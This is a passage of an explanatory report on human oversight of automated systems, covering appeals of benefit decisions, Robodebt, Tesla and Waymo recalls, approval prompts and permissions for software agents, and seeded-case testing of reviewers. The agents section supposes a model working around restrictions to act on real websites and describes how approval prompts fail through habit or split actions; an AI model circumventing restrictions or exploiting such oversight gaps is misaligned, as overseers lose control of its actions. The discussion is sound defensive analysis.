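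OMB's 2024 memorandum covered most of these steps for rights-impacting AI. When the use of AI led to an adverse decision about a particular person, such as a denial of benefits, the agency had to notify that person, provide a clear way to contact it and, where applicable, explain the right to appeal. OMB reminded agencies of their existing duties to give reasons but added no new ones. Where practicable, agencies also had to offer timely human consideration and a possible remedy without unnecessarily burdening the person. If an appeal was impossible, they had to arrange some other form of human oversight.

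People could also opt out of the AI and have a human handle their case, where practicable. An opt-out takes effect before the decision, but people still have to know about it and act in time. OMB exempted AI used solely to detect fraud, deal with cybersecurity incidents or conduct criminal investigations, presumably because guilty people would be especially likely to opt out. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair or would cause the agency undue hardship. The benefits agency might claim the fraud exemption, but its model is meant to identify people who no longer qualify, and most of them have probably done nothing dishonest.

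OMB's 2025 replacement requires agencies to ensure access to timely human review and a chance to appeal negative impacts, "when appropriate". This gives agencies more discretion than "where practicable", since an agency may decide that an appeal it could easily provide is not appropriate. The minimum practices no longer include notifying the individual, and an opt-out remains only for pilot programmes, when possible.

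Other laws still require notice of many benefit decisions, so the change matters most where no such law applies. In those cases, few people might know they can appeal, even if the agency's appeals process is excellent.

### How many errors appeals correct

Suppose 10% of the 40 wrongly treated claimants appeal and 80% of those win. Then four people appeal, about three get their payments back, and about 37 do not. If a is the share of wrongly treated people who appeal and w is the share of those appellants who win, appeals correct a × w of the errors, which is 8% here.

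Fairer hearings alone would add little, because even if all four appellants won, the agency would correct four errors instead of three. Doubling the share of claimants who appeal would correct about six, and correcting half of the 40 errors would require 62.5% of the affected claimants to appeal. Appeals also would not correct the 45 payments that the agency's reviewers wrongly let continue each month, because claimants have no reason to appeal against those.

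Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the public Medicare insurance for older and disabled Americans, often require approval before treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials (about 470,000), and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed (about 380,000). Appeals therefore changed roughly 9% of all denials. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the figures do not separate those from the rest.

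The reversals do not show that four-fifths of all denials were wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and KFF points out that a reversal may only mean that the first request lacked a document. Had every denial been appealed, about 9% would have been overturned if none of the additional appeals succeeded, and 81% if they succeeded as often as the actual ones. The appeal figures alone are not enough to narrow this range. Even patients who won their appeals may have had to wait for treatment their doctors had ordered.

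The rates also differ widely between insurers. People appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS, and the success rate ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. In traditional Medicare, which requires prior approval for far fewer services, people appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022 and won only 28.7% of those appeals. An agency should therefore measure its own rates before relying on anyone else's.

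Decisions can be faulty even when few people appeal. Australia's Department of Human Services tested its new approach on about 2,600 people in 2015. It received 45 appeals, about 2%, and noted that this was below the normal rate. Glenn records that by the time the department wrote up the pilot, review officers had decided eight of these appeals and changed the result in seven. Most of the changes were small, and eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the changes were a reason to examine some of the debts that nobody had appealed.

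### Robodebt

Robodebt compared the earnings people had reported to Centrelink each fortnight with the annual earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. If someone did not supply fortnightly figures, the system divided the tax office's total evenly over the period the employer had given. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job, claims benefits and truthfully reports no earnings. If her employer's record covers the whole year, the system records her as earning $500 in each of the 26 fortnights, and she appears to have hidden $500 of earnings in every fortnight she was on benefits. Michigan's unemployment agency made much the same mistake with quarterly wages.

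Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. They could require employers to hand over payroll records, and their guidelines allowed averaging only after they had tried every other way to find the real figures. The department expected the new system to handle about 783,000 cases in 2016–17. The department also stopped asking employers for records and left people to prove what they had earned up to six years before, although the tax office told people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years.

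According to the tax data, Ms H had worked for one business throughout 2010–11, but she told the Ombudsman that she had left in November 2010. The business had since changed hands several times, and she could not get payslips. She said staff told her there was nothing she could do without them. Her debt of $5,874.53 was eventually reduced to zero.

After an outcry, the department paused the system in January 2017 and improved the procedure. It added the compliance team's phone number to the letters, first in bold on the front page and then, in the February version, in ordinary type on the back. It sent first letters by registered post, added a further reminder and tried to call people who had not finished the process. People could now ask for a review by phone, and staff assessed more of the complicated cases by hand. The department also stopped automatically charging a 10% recovery fee to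 people who responded.

Glenn welcomed these changes in April 2017 and asked for more, including a clear warning about averaging. He was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had when it raised them. That condition obscured the main problem, which was that the system raised many debts because the department lacked the fortnightly figures. Glenn noticed that the department had never estimated how many debts were too high, and he suggested testing a large sample that included people who had not replied.

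The Ombudsman also concluded that the system was lawful, and its use resumed. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The government then stopped raising debts from averages alone, cancelled the debts that relied on averages and promised to repay the money. The Royal Commission later found that the scheme had not calculated income as the law required.

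The improved letters therefore came before most of the harm. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, about four-fifths of the total. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the Royal Commission, estimates that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people.

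Better procedure helped people who had kept their payslips, because they could now find someone to give the payslips to. But the department still had no lawful basis for charging people who hadn't kept them. Ms H would only have learned from a perfectly clear letter that the department was going to assume she had worked all year unless she could prove otherwise.

Appeals did address the central fault. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister says the Royal Commission found 424 cases in which the tribunal had rejected averaging. The minister was attacking political opponents, but the count came from the inquiry. The government neither appealed against these decisions nor changed its method.

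*Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the tribunal's decisions. Those decisions would have become public if either department had appealed to the tribunal's second tier, but neither did. So the tribunal helped the people who brought the 424 cases, about one for every thousand people with a debt, while the department kept averaging everyone else's income.

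### What carries over to AI

Robodebt was rule-based automation: people wrote its averaging formula rather than deriving it from data. Both of OMB's memoranda exclude such systems from their definition of AI. The problems with letters, evidence and debt collection, and the legal problem, would be the same whatever kind of software had produced the debts. If the law requires the benefits agency to establish what a claimant actually earned, and the agency's model only estimates this from the claimant's work history, the agency has to change the method or stop using it, however good its appeals process is.

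A fault that affects many cases could be harder to find in a learned model than in a fixed formula. Once a tribunal rejects a formula, the department can list every debt calculated with it. A model's errors may have no such common formula, so officials may settle each successful appeal as an isolated mistake. To find a shared fault, the department would have to record why each appeal succeeded and look for similarities, such as several cases involving the same employer.

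### Who appeals?

When an agency takes away someone's income, it owes that person an explanation and a hearing, even if the decision turns out to be right. Part of the case for appeals therefore holds regardless of how many errors they correct.

An agency can also use appeals and complaints for monitoring, provided it counts them. Glenn calls complaints "a free and valuable resource". By the end of February 2017, the Department of Human Services had recorded complaints about fewer than 1% of its letters, partly because it did not count people who had asked for a reassessment. Approaches to the Ombudsman about Centrelink rose from 835 in July 2016 to 1,563 in January 2017. The Royal Commission recommended that officials identify significant tribunal decisions and report them to senior staff, and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

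A serious objection is that people who appeal are not typical of those a system harms. Ms D described herself as reasonably well educated and had kept her payslips and a diary of her hours, but she still found the process confusing. People who were homeless, ill, abroad or unable to read the letter were less likely to appeal.

This can mislead an agency about whom its errors affect. Suppose that 30 of the 40 wrongly treated claimants do casual work and move house often, and 5% of them appeal. The other ten have steady jobs and addresses, and 25% of them appeal. The overall appeal rate is still 10%, but on average the agency receives 1.5 appeals a month from the casual workers and 2.5 from the others. An agency that relied on its appeal records would think that most of the errors affect people in steady jobs, when three-quarters affect casual workers.

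The objection rules out using appeals to estimate how common errors are or whom they affect. To estimate those, the agency has to check a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody contested. But a single appeal can be enough to prove that a fault exists, even if the person who brought it is unusual.

The agency can then correct the same fault for people who never appealed. If one of the three successful claimants shows that a payroll database has been reporting annual earnings as monthly ones, the agency can search its records for other cases with that fault. If it finds 24 among the other 37, it can restore those payments without waiting for appeals, bringing the total number of corrections to 27.

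## Supervising vehicles and software agents

Self-driving cars and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer act continuously, so a supervisor often has to catch a mistake while it is happening. A driver may have two seconds to react, after weeks in which the car needed no help, whereas a caseworker can put a difficult file aside until the afternoon. People are poor at spotting rare errors even when they have plenty of time. The damage may also be permanent. An agency can repay a claimant who wins an appeal, but an injury can last for life, and a deleted database is gone unless somebody kept a copy.

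### The seconds a driver has

Someone who takes over from a machine needs time to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is and act. The time available ends when acting can no longer prevent the harm. In a car, this point comes well before the collision because braking also takes time.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) under automatic control, and a fire engine is standing in its lane 120 metres ahead. The system does not react. If hard braking reduces the car's speed by 7.5 metres per second every second, the car needs 60 metres to stop. The driver therefore has to brake within the first 60 metres, which the car covers in two seconds. For a distance d, a speed v and a braking rate b, the time available is:

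d/v − v/(2b)

Here that is 4 − 2 = 2 seconds. A driver who takes half a second for each of the three steps starts braking after 1.5 seconds and stops 15 metres short of the fire engine. A driver who was looking at a phone and needs three seconds to start braking hits it at about 47 mph. These reaction times are illustrative, and real ones vary with the driver and the situation.

The second driver would need a warning when the fire engine was at least 150 metres away. If the car's sensors can't recognise it until 120 metres, no warning about it will come early enough at that speed. At 57 mph, however, three seconds would be just enough, so slowing the car down can help where a louder alarm cannot. Another option is to monitor the driver and warn about inattention before any hazard appears, as Tesla tried to do.

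### Tesla's recall of December 2023

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, spent more than two years investigating whether drivers were doing so. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes. Investigators set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault.

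In 211 of the other 467 crashes, the Tesla struck something in front of it although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering, and in 145 it left a slippery road. The investigators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part.

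In the largest group of crashes, an attentive driver would have had enough time to react. NHTSA put much of the blame on Autopilot's design. The system did so much of the driving that it encouraged drivers to trust it, but its checks on whether they were paying attention were weak.

On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall covering an estimated 2,031,220 vehicles. Its notice accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, although Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports that the company disagreed with the regulator's findings. Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update with five parts:

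- Drivers could choose to turn Autopilot on with one pull of the control instead of two. With this setting, accidentally overriding the steering would also turn off the automatic speed control, and the car would slow down noticeably to alert the driver.
- Away from highways, the car would check attention more strictly as it approached traffic controls such as stop signs.
- The car would monitor the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
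- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. This would happen after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera.
- On two models, the warnings would appear in larger type and higher on the screen.

The update was a technical mitigation because it changed the software. However, none of its five parts made Autopilot better at recognising a stationary fire engine, and most of the update could reduce crashes only by changing what drivers did.

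NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and on the same day opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy is adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes since the update, with no recorded injuries. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, nine of the cars hit something in front of them, six lost grip and five crashed after an accidental steering override, the same three types of crash as before.

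Twenty crashes alone do not show that the remedy failed, because an update that halved the crash rate would still leave many crashes. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven each week with and without the update. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent.

The regulator was also concerned about the remedy itself. Its engineers tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had also since changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring that follows activation. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" there was much analysis proving the changes would improve safety.

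Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counted 2,007,492 vehicles as remedied by the end of 2025, nearly 99% of the total. This figure shows how many cars received the update, but not whether their drivers pay more attention. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by late 2026. There is some reason to doubt that drivers are more attentive, because they can keep a hand on the wheel to satisfy the car's checks while thinking about something else.

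### Waymo and the school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin began passing school buses that were displaying their stop signals, although Texas requires drivers to stop for them. The cars carry passengers without a driver, so Waymo could not respond to the fault by warning drivers about it.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release from August. The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, so a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on.

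Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. The company installed a correction in all the affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, then filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions. The repair was fast and, unlike Tesla's remedy, directly corrected the system's mistake.

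The Austin school district complained in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, of 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of them, a car drove past a bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of those five cars may not yet have had the correction, since the rollout took until 17 November, but the district could not tell which cars were safe.

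The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo had done so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo had not, and the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, told WSMV that the company disagreed with the district's risk assessment and had "respectfully declined to stop operating" (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025).

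A pause would have protected pupils from Waymo's cars at those hours even if the engineers had misdiagnosed the fault. But it would also have put some passengers into cars driven by people, who illegally pass school buses too. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do so before it decided on a recall. Comparing the risks requires knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each commit this violation per encounter with a bus, which a count of 19 violations doesn't show. The district's condition for ending the pause was unrealistic, because nobody can guarantee that a car will never break the law. Even so, a pause of a few weeks, until cars with the new software had encountered a reasonable number of buses without a violation, would have been a modest burden when children were crossing the road.

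The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of another incident in Austin, on 12 January 2026, that involved a human check. A Waymo car with nobody in it stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars that were not Waymo's also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

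The car was behaving correctly until the remote worker gave it a wrong answer. In the terms used for caseworkers, this was a false reversal, and the worker made it in the few moments available to answer such a question. The preliminary account does not explain the mistake. Waymo had allowed one remote worker's answer to release a car that was already in a safe position.

In November 2026 NHTSA also opened a recall query into Waymo's remedy. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* (2026) notes that most of the incidents reported during its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the remedy. This does not show that violations became more frequent, because the cars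 have been on the road longer with the remedy than they were with the fault. Waymo says it has had no citations involving school buses since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

NHTSA intends to identify the causes of the later incidents. If some of them began with a wrong answer from a remote worker, another software fix aimed only at the original fault would not prevent similar incidents.

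### Approval prompts and habit

A software agent may edit files, run commands or send messages. The usual way to keep a person in control is an approval prompt. Before certain actions, the agent stops, shows what it is about to do and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. Because the agent waits, the user doesn't have the driver's problem of having only two seconds to respond.

Approval prompts are a weak safeguard because there are so many of them. Suppose an agent asks a programmer for approval 200 times a day, and one proposed action in 1,000 would do serious harm. The programmer will see a harmful request about once every five working days, after approving hundreds of harmless ones. Reading each request carefully delays the work and usually reveals nothing wrong. The programmer is unlikely to still be reading closely on the fifth day, given how often radiologists miss rare cancers.

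As with caseworkers, the approval rate alone can't show whether this has happened, because even a perfect reviewer in this example would approve 99.9% of requests.

Each approval prompt also covers a single action. An agent might ask to copy a customer file into a temporary folder and, an hour later, to upload the folder's contents. A programmer could reasonably approve both requests without noticing that together they would publish customers' data.

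People can review each request more carefully when a software agent asks for approval less often. A programmer who spends ten seconds on each of 200 requests a day spends about 33 minutes reviewing them. If only ten involve something irreversible, such as deleting records or sending an email, the programmer could review only those ten and give each more than three minutes in the same total time.

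### How developers oversee their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents that write code. Almost all used agents several times a week. Their oversight began before the agent started, when they restricted what it could do and worked out a plan with it. They could also watch the agent at work, and they reviewed the results afterwards.

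The developers rarely watched the agent work live. Most never actively followed its account of its reasoning, and those who looked usually only glanced at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the developers had divided the work into small tasks, which the agent finished quickly. Stepping in did not always help. One developer found that an agent that had gone off course would not recover after a correction, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

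Restrictions varied too. One developer kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete, while another had barely changed the default settings. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked, and one depended on another team to set it up.

Most of the checking came at the end, and it was hard because the developers had not written the code themselves. One spent a long time trying to understand a program in order to change something as small as the font size. Asking the agent to correct a mistake could mean reviewing everything again, because it might have changed other parts of the code as well. The developers had therefore adopted shortcuts:

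- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They ran tests and took a pass as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed summaries, file names or parts of the code for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know well. One had shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to him a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit".

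Some of these shortcuts are riskier than others. Tests are good evidence if a person has thought carefully about what the program must do, and several developers stressed that everything depended on the quality of the tests. But if the agent misunderstands the task and writes both the code and the tests, both can contain the same error, and the code will pass. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Their agreement helps only if the agents make different mistakes. Two caseworkers who read the same payroll figure can agree and both be wrong if the figure is wrong.

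The developers were more careful when more was at stake. One developer working on part of a larger system read and approved every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. This seems a sensible way to divide limited attention, as long as nobody later puts the prototypes into service.

Twelve of the 17 programmers worked at Microsoft, as did the three researchers, and the study describes what the programmers said they did without measuring how many errors they caught. It also concerns small tasks. A developer who leaves an agent working for hours has more reason to watch it, but also far more to read. These programmers were experienced and had generous resources, so less expert users probably supervise their agents less well.

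### Giving an agent less power

If people are unlikely to watch an agent closely, an organisation can reduce what they have to watch, most simply by giving the agent fewer permissions. An agent that summarises claimants' files needs to read them, but it does not need a password that lets it alter payments. Withholding the password works equally well throughout a shift, whereas a human approver may become less attentive as they tire.

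A list of permitted actions is usually safer than a list of forbidden ones, because whoever writes the forbidden list has to foresee every way of doing damage. For example, an agent that is forbidden to delete a file but allowed to edit it can still erase the contents. But if the list of permitted actions is short, the agent will often get stuck and need help, and users who tire of this may permit every action.

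Reviewing logs afterwards works for actions that people can reverse. If an agent reorganises a shared folder and the system keeps the earlier version, somebody can check the log the next day and restore anything important. If the agent emails a claimant's medical details to the wrong person, checking the log will reveal the mistake but won't get the details back. An organisation therefore has to sort actions by whether it can undo them, which isn't always obvious. A wrong change to a claimant's address is easy to reverse in the database, but correcting it won't retrieve a letter already sent to the wrong address.

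A developer might find during tests that its model has taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The developer could keep the internet connection and assign more people to watch, or run all tests without live internet access.

Additional human monitors would have to spot a few bad actions among many ordinary ones and stop each one before it reached someone else's website. A test without a live internet connection cannot affect an outside website, even if no one is watching. The model should also have no control over this barrier, since a model that works around one restriction may also work around an instruction.

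The developer can disconnect its agent from the internet because it is only testing. It can build imitation websites, although they will be less realistic and testing on them may miss some faults. A travel company whose agent books flights cannot disconnect it and still sell tickets. It would need a narrower restriction, such as access to a few approved sites and a spending limit.

### Can agencies afford a human in the loop?

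If an agent takes 5,000 actions a day, reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take about 42 hours. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas wanted agents to do the work and then report back.

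Rojas wanted agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role". He would let them run without a person only if the agency had a good risk management framework, had analysed its networks and had a well-protected buffer zone between those networks and the outside world. The agency would also monitor its networks and tools continuously. So he was proposing to replace approval of individual steps with restrictions and monitoring.

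Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued the opposite at the same event. Will describes him as in favour of humans in the loop and quotes his comparison with handing a gun to a child, where "you are still responsible for the consequences".

Phogat is right about responsibility, but an agency can be responsible for a software agent without approving its every step. A parent does more for safety by locking a gun away than by handing it to a child and watching. For routine computer maintenance, Rojas's conditions may well protect people better than a tired employee who clicks "allow" all day.

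His argument is much weaker for decisions about people. An agent whose only permission is to stop benefit payments can still cause someone to lose their home. Restricting its permissions prevents it from doing anything else, but doesn't establish whether a particular claimant still qualifies. Leaving that judgement to the agent is no safer when staff are short. If the benefits agency can properly review only 600 cases a month, it can limit the agent to 600.

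OMB's 2025 memorandum requires federal agencies using high-impact AI to have human oversight suitable for the use, with no general exemption for agencies short of staff. But an agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must justify the waiver in writing with a risk assessment and confirm each year that it is still valid, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Using a waiver is more honest than appointing reviewers who have no time to review, because outsiders can see that the safeguard is missing.

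### Fail-safes

OMB's 2024 memorandum called for an automatic fail-safe where immediate human intervention was not practicable. Its 2025 replacement requires one for high-impact AI "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". The requirement covers more situations because it no longer depends on whether a person could intervene, but an agency can now avoid it by showing that a fail-safe is impracticable or inconsistent with the agency's existing practices.

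A footnote in the newer memorandum covers safety mechanisms that must act immediately. Automatic emergency braking would be an example, since it would be useless if it had to wait for human approval. The agency must still decide what oversight is appropriate. It could, for example, have engineers review every activation afterwards.

The designer of a fail-safe has to choose what triggers it, what state it puts the system into and what allows the system to leave that state. Waymo's cars left the stopped state too soon. In autumn 2025, they stopped for school buses and then moved off because the software calculated that they were in the way. In January 2026, a car did the same because of one wrong answer from a remote worker. Waymo could require a car to stay where it is until its sensors detect that the stop arm has folded back, or until a second remote worker independently confirms that it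 may go. Either rule would block some traffic whenever a car mistook an ordinary bus for a loading school bus.

The right fail-safe state depends on the surroundings. Standing still is safe behind a school bus but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway, where a car should slow down and look for somewhere to pull over. Engineers expect a driverless car like Waymo's to manage this without help. Autopilot relies on the driver, so its fail-safe also has to work when the driver does not respond.

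The trigger is a weak point if the system has to detect its own failure. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable system than Autopilot, is supposed to detect when poor visibility impairs it and alert the driver. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating how the system responds to poor visibility, and its records list nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA (2026) later upgraded the inquiry to examine whether the system detects the problem and alerts the driver "with sufficient time to respond". If the system doesn't detect the problem, it will neither slow the car nor warn the driver. A separate visibility sensor would make the trigger less dependent on the driving system.

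Fail-safes for software can be much simpler. An agent can treat an unanswered approval prompt as a refusal, and a database can save a copy before it deletes anything, so that the deletion can be reversed. The benefits agency could set its payment system to keep paying unless a caseworker has confirmed the model's recommendation by the deadline. Payments would then continue even if the whole review team were ill, though claimants could still be harmed if a caseworker confirmed a wrong recommendation.

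## How to test whether a safeguard has reduced the risk

Installing a safeguard, as Tesla did with its Autopilot update, doesn't prove that it works. The organisation has to find out whether the safeguard is in place, whether people operate it well, and whether fewer people come to harm. Managers can easily mistake success on one of these for success on another.

Suppose the benefits agency's records show that caseworkers reviewed all 1,000 recommendations last month, so the safeguard is in place. A test with known answers shows that they catch 60% of the errors and wrongly reverse 5% of the right recommendations, so they perform fairly well. But the payment system acts on the model's recommendations on the first of the month and doesn't import the caseworkers' corrections until the second. The 60 claimants whose cases were corrected still miss a payment, as do the 40 whose errors the caseworkers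 missed, so 100 households go without money, as before.

Harm can also stay level because the model has become worse. If a new fault raised its errors from 100 to 250 and caseworkers caught 60% of them, 100 wrongful stops would remain. The review would have prevented 150, but the agency would still have as many wrongful stops as before. The agency therefore needs to compare the harm both with last month's and with what would have happened without the review.

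### Figures from the agency's own records

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reverse, is the easiest figure to collect. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit toolkit, tells organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. The rate means little until the agency compares it with the model's error rate, which it has to measure separately. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, an override rate of 3% means that reviewers left most errors uncorrected, while a rate of 20% means that at least half of the overrides were mistakes.

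An override rate close to the error rate is almost no evidence that caseworkers are catching the errors. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, caseworkers who reverse 60 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones make 105 overrides. A colleague who reversed 105 recommendations at random would have the same override rate but catch only ten or eleven errors. A target for overrides would be a bad idea, because caseworkers could meet it by reversing whichever recommendations are easiest to reverse.

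Time per case is mainly useful for identifying reviews that were too short to be real. Reviews at Cigna averaged 1.2 seconds, which is not enough time to read a patient's file. But a recorded time of 20 minutes doesn't prove that anyone read the file, because it may include time the caseworker spent on the phone. Averages also hide differences between cases. A caseworker who spends 38 minutes on half the files and two minutes on the rest has the same average as one who spends 20 minutes on each. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly, so managers should be careful not to treat a fall in time per case as an achievement.

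Successful appeals are a more direct measure of the harm. At the appeal and success rates assumed earlier, a fall in wrongful stops from 100 to 40 would reduce successful appeals from eight a month to about three, but a drop that small could easily be due to chance. There is also a delay, since an appeal that succeeds in June may concern a payment that stopped in February, before the review began. Successful appeals may also fall even if wrongful stops don't, because some claimants may see no point in appealing if the letter now tells them that a person has checked their case.

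To compare wrongful stops between groups, the agency has to know which group each person belongs to. The ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report* describes hiring tools that inferred candidates' gender or ethnicity from their applications, sometimes from just a name. The ICO considers such guesses too inaccurate to monitor bias effectively. Randomly assigning people to the wrong group makes a gap look smaller. Suppose two equally large groups have wrongful-stop rates of 2% and 6%. If the agency mistakenly puts a fifth of each group into the other, it will measure rates of 2.8% and 5.2%, and the gap will appear to be 2.4 points instead of four.

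The test should include delay and cost because a safeguard can create new burdens. Chohlas-Wood recommends that evaluations of extra checks on food assistance measure processing times and applicants' paperwork as well as payment errors. A shorter queue may only mean that reviewers have stopped reading the cases. Cost per correction can also mislead because it leaves out new errors. If 1,000 reviews cost about $13,300 and correct 60 errors, each correction costs about $222. But if the caseworkers also make 45 new errors, and both kinds of error count equally, the net reduction is 15 errors, at nearly $890 each.

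### Seeded cases and airport X-rays

The agency can't calculate the catch rate from any of these records because it doesn't know which of its everyday recommendations were wrong. It can estimate the rate by placing test cases with known answers, called seeded cases, among a reviewer's real cases without announcing them.

Airports have long used this method to test the screeners who look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. Software inserts a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues write in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener notices the item and presses a button, the system immediately reveals that the threat was false. At the European airport in that study, the screener then had to examine the bag again without the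 false item.

Buser and colleagues analysed four years of that airport's records, covering about 1.2 million inserted images and 728 screeners. Some images are much easier to spot than others, so a score based on a few images depends largely on luck. With about 100 images per screener, roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, which is the usual minimum for rough comparisons. The recommended minimum is 80% when a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 80% took between 159 and 324 images per screener in half a year.

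The larger numbers came from the later periods, when screeners were detecting over 90% of the images. When nearly everyone scores close to the maximum, the test no longer separates good screeners from very good ones. The records cannot show whether the screeners improved or came to recognise the images, which were drawn from libraries of about 1,000 each.

The researchers also compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, so the scores do reflect screeners' ability to find real items. But the screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than they found of the inserted images. Seeded cases are therefore better for comparing reviewers, or one month with another, than for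 estimating how many real errors get through.

*Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), testimony from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that nearly 14% of American airports sent no inserted-image results to the national database in fiscal year 2013. Officials said this was partly because new X-ray machines were incompatible with the software, which had stopped testing on them for long periods. According to GAO (2016), the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has since acted on the recommendation to submit complete results.

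The TSA also had doubts about its covert tests, which local staff ran. It hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, and Grover reports that screeners at most of those airports did worse than they had in the local tests. The first results appeared to confirm an earlier suspicion that the local tests had not stayed secret.

The benefits agency could make seeded cases by changing the names on old files that investigators have already settled. It would need to include correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, because otherwise a caseworker who objected to everything would get a perfect score. (The European airport's data had this gap because they contained no usable record of false alarms.) Some of the wrong recommendations should contain the newly found fault, and the agency must make sure that no seeded file can stop a real person's payment.

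Seeded files test how well caseworkers read what is on the screen, but not whether they look for evidence elsewhere, because a caseworker who telephones an invented employer won't reach anyone. The agency can test this too by having a colleague play the employer. The ICO suggests a similar exercise, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

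### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the caseworkers catch 55 of 92 seeded errors, or about 60%. Another 92 cases would probably give a slightly different result. For a measured rate p and a sample of n cases, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

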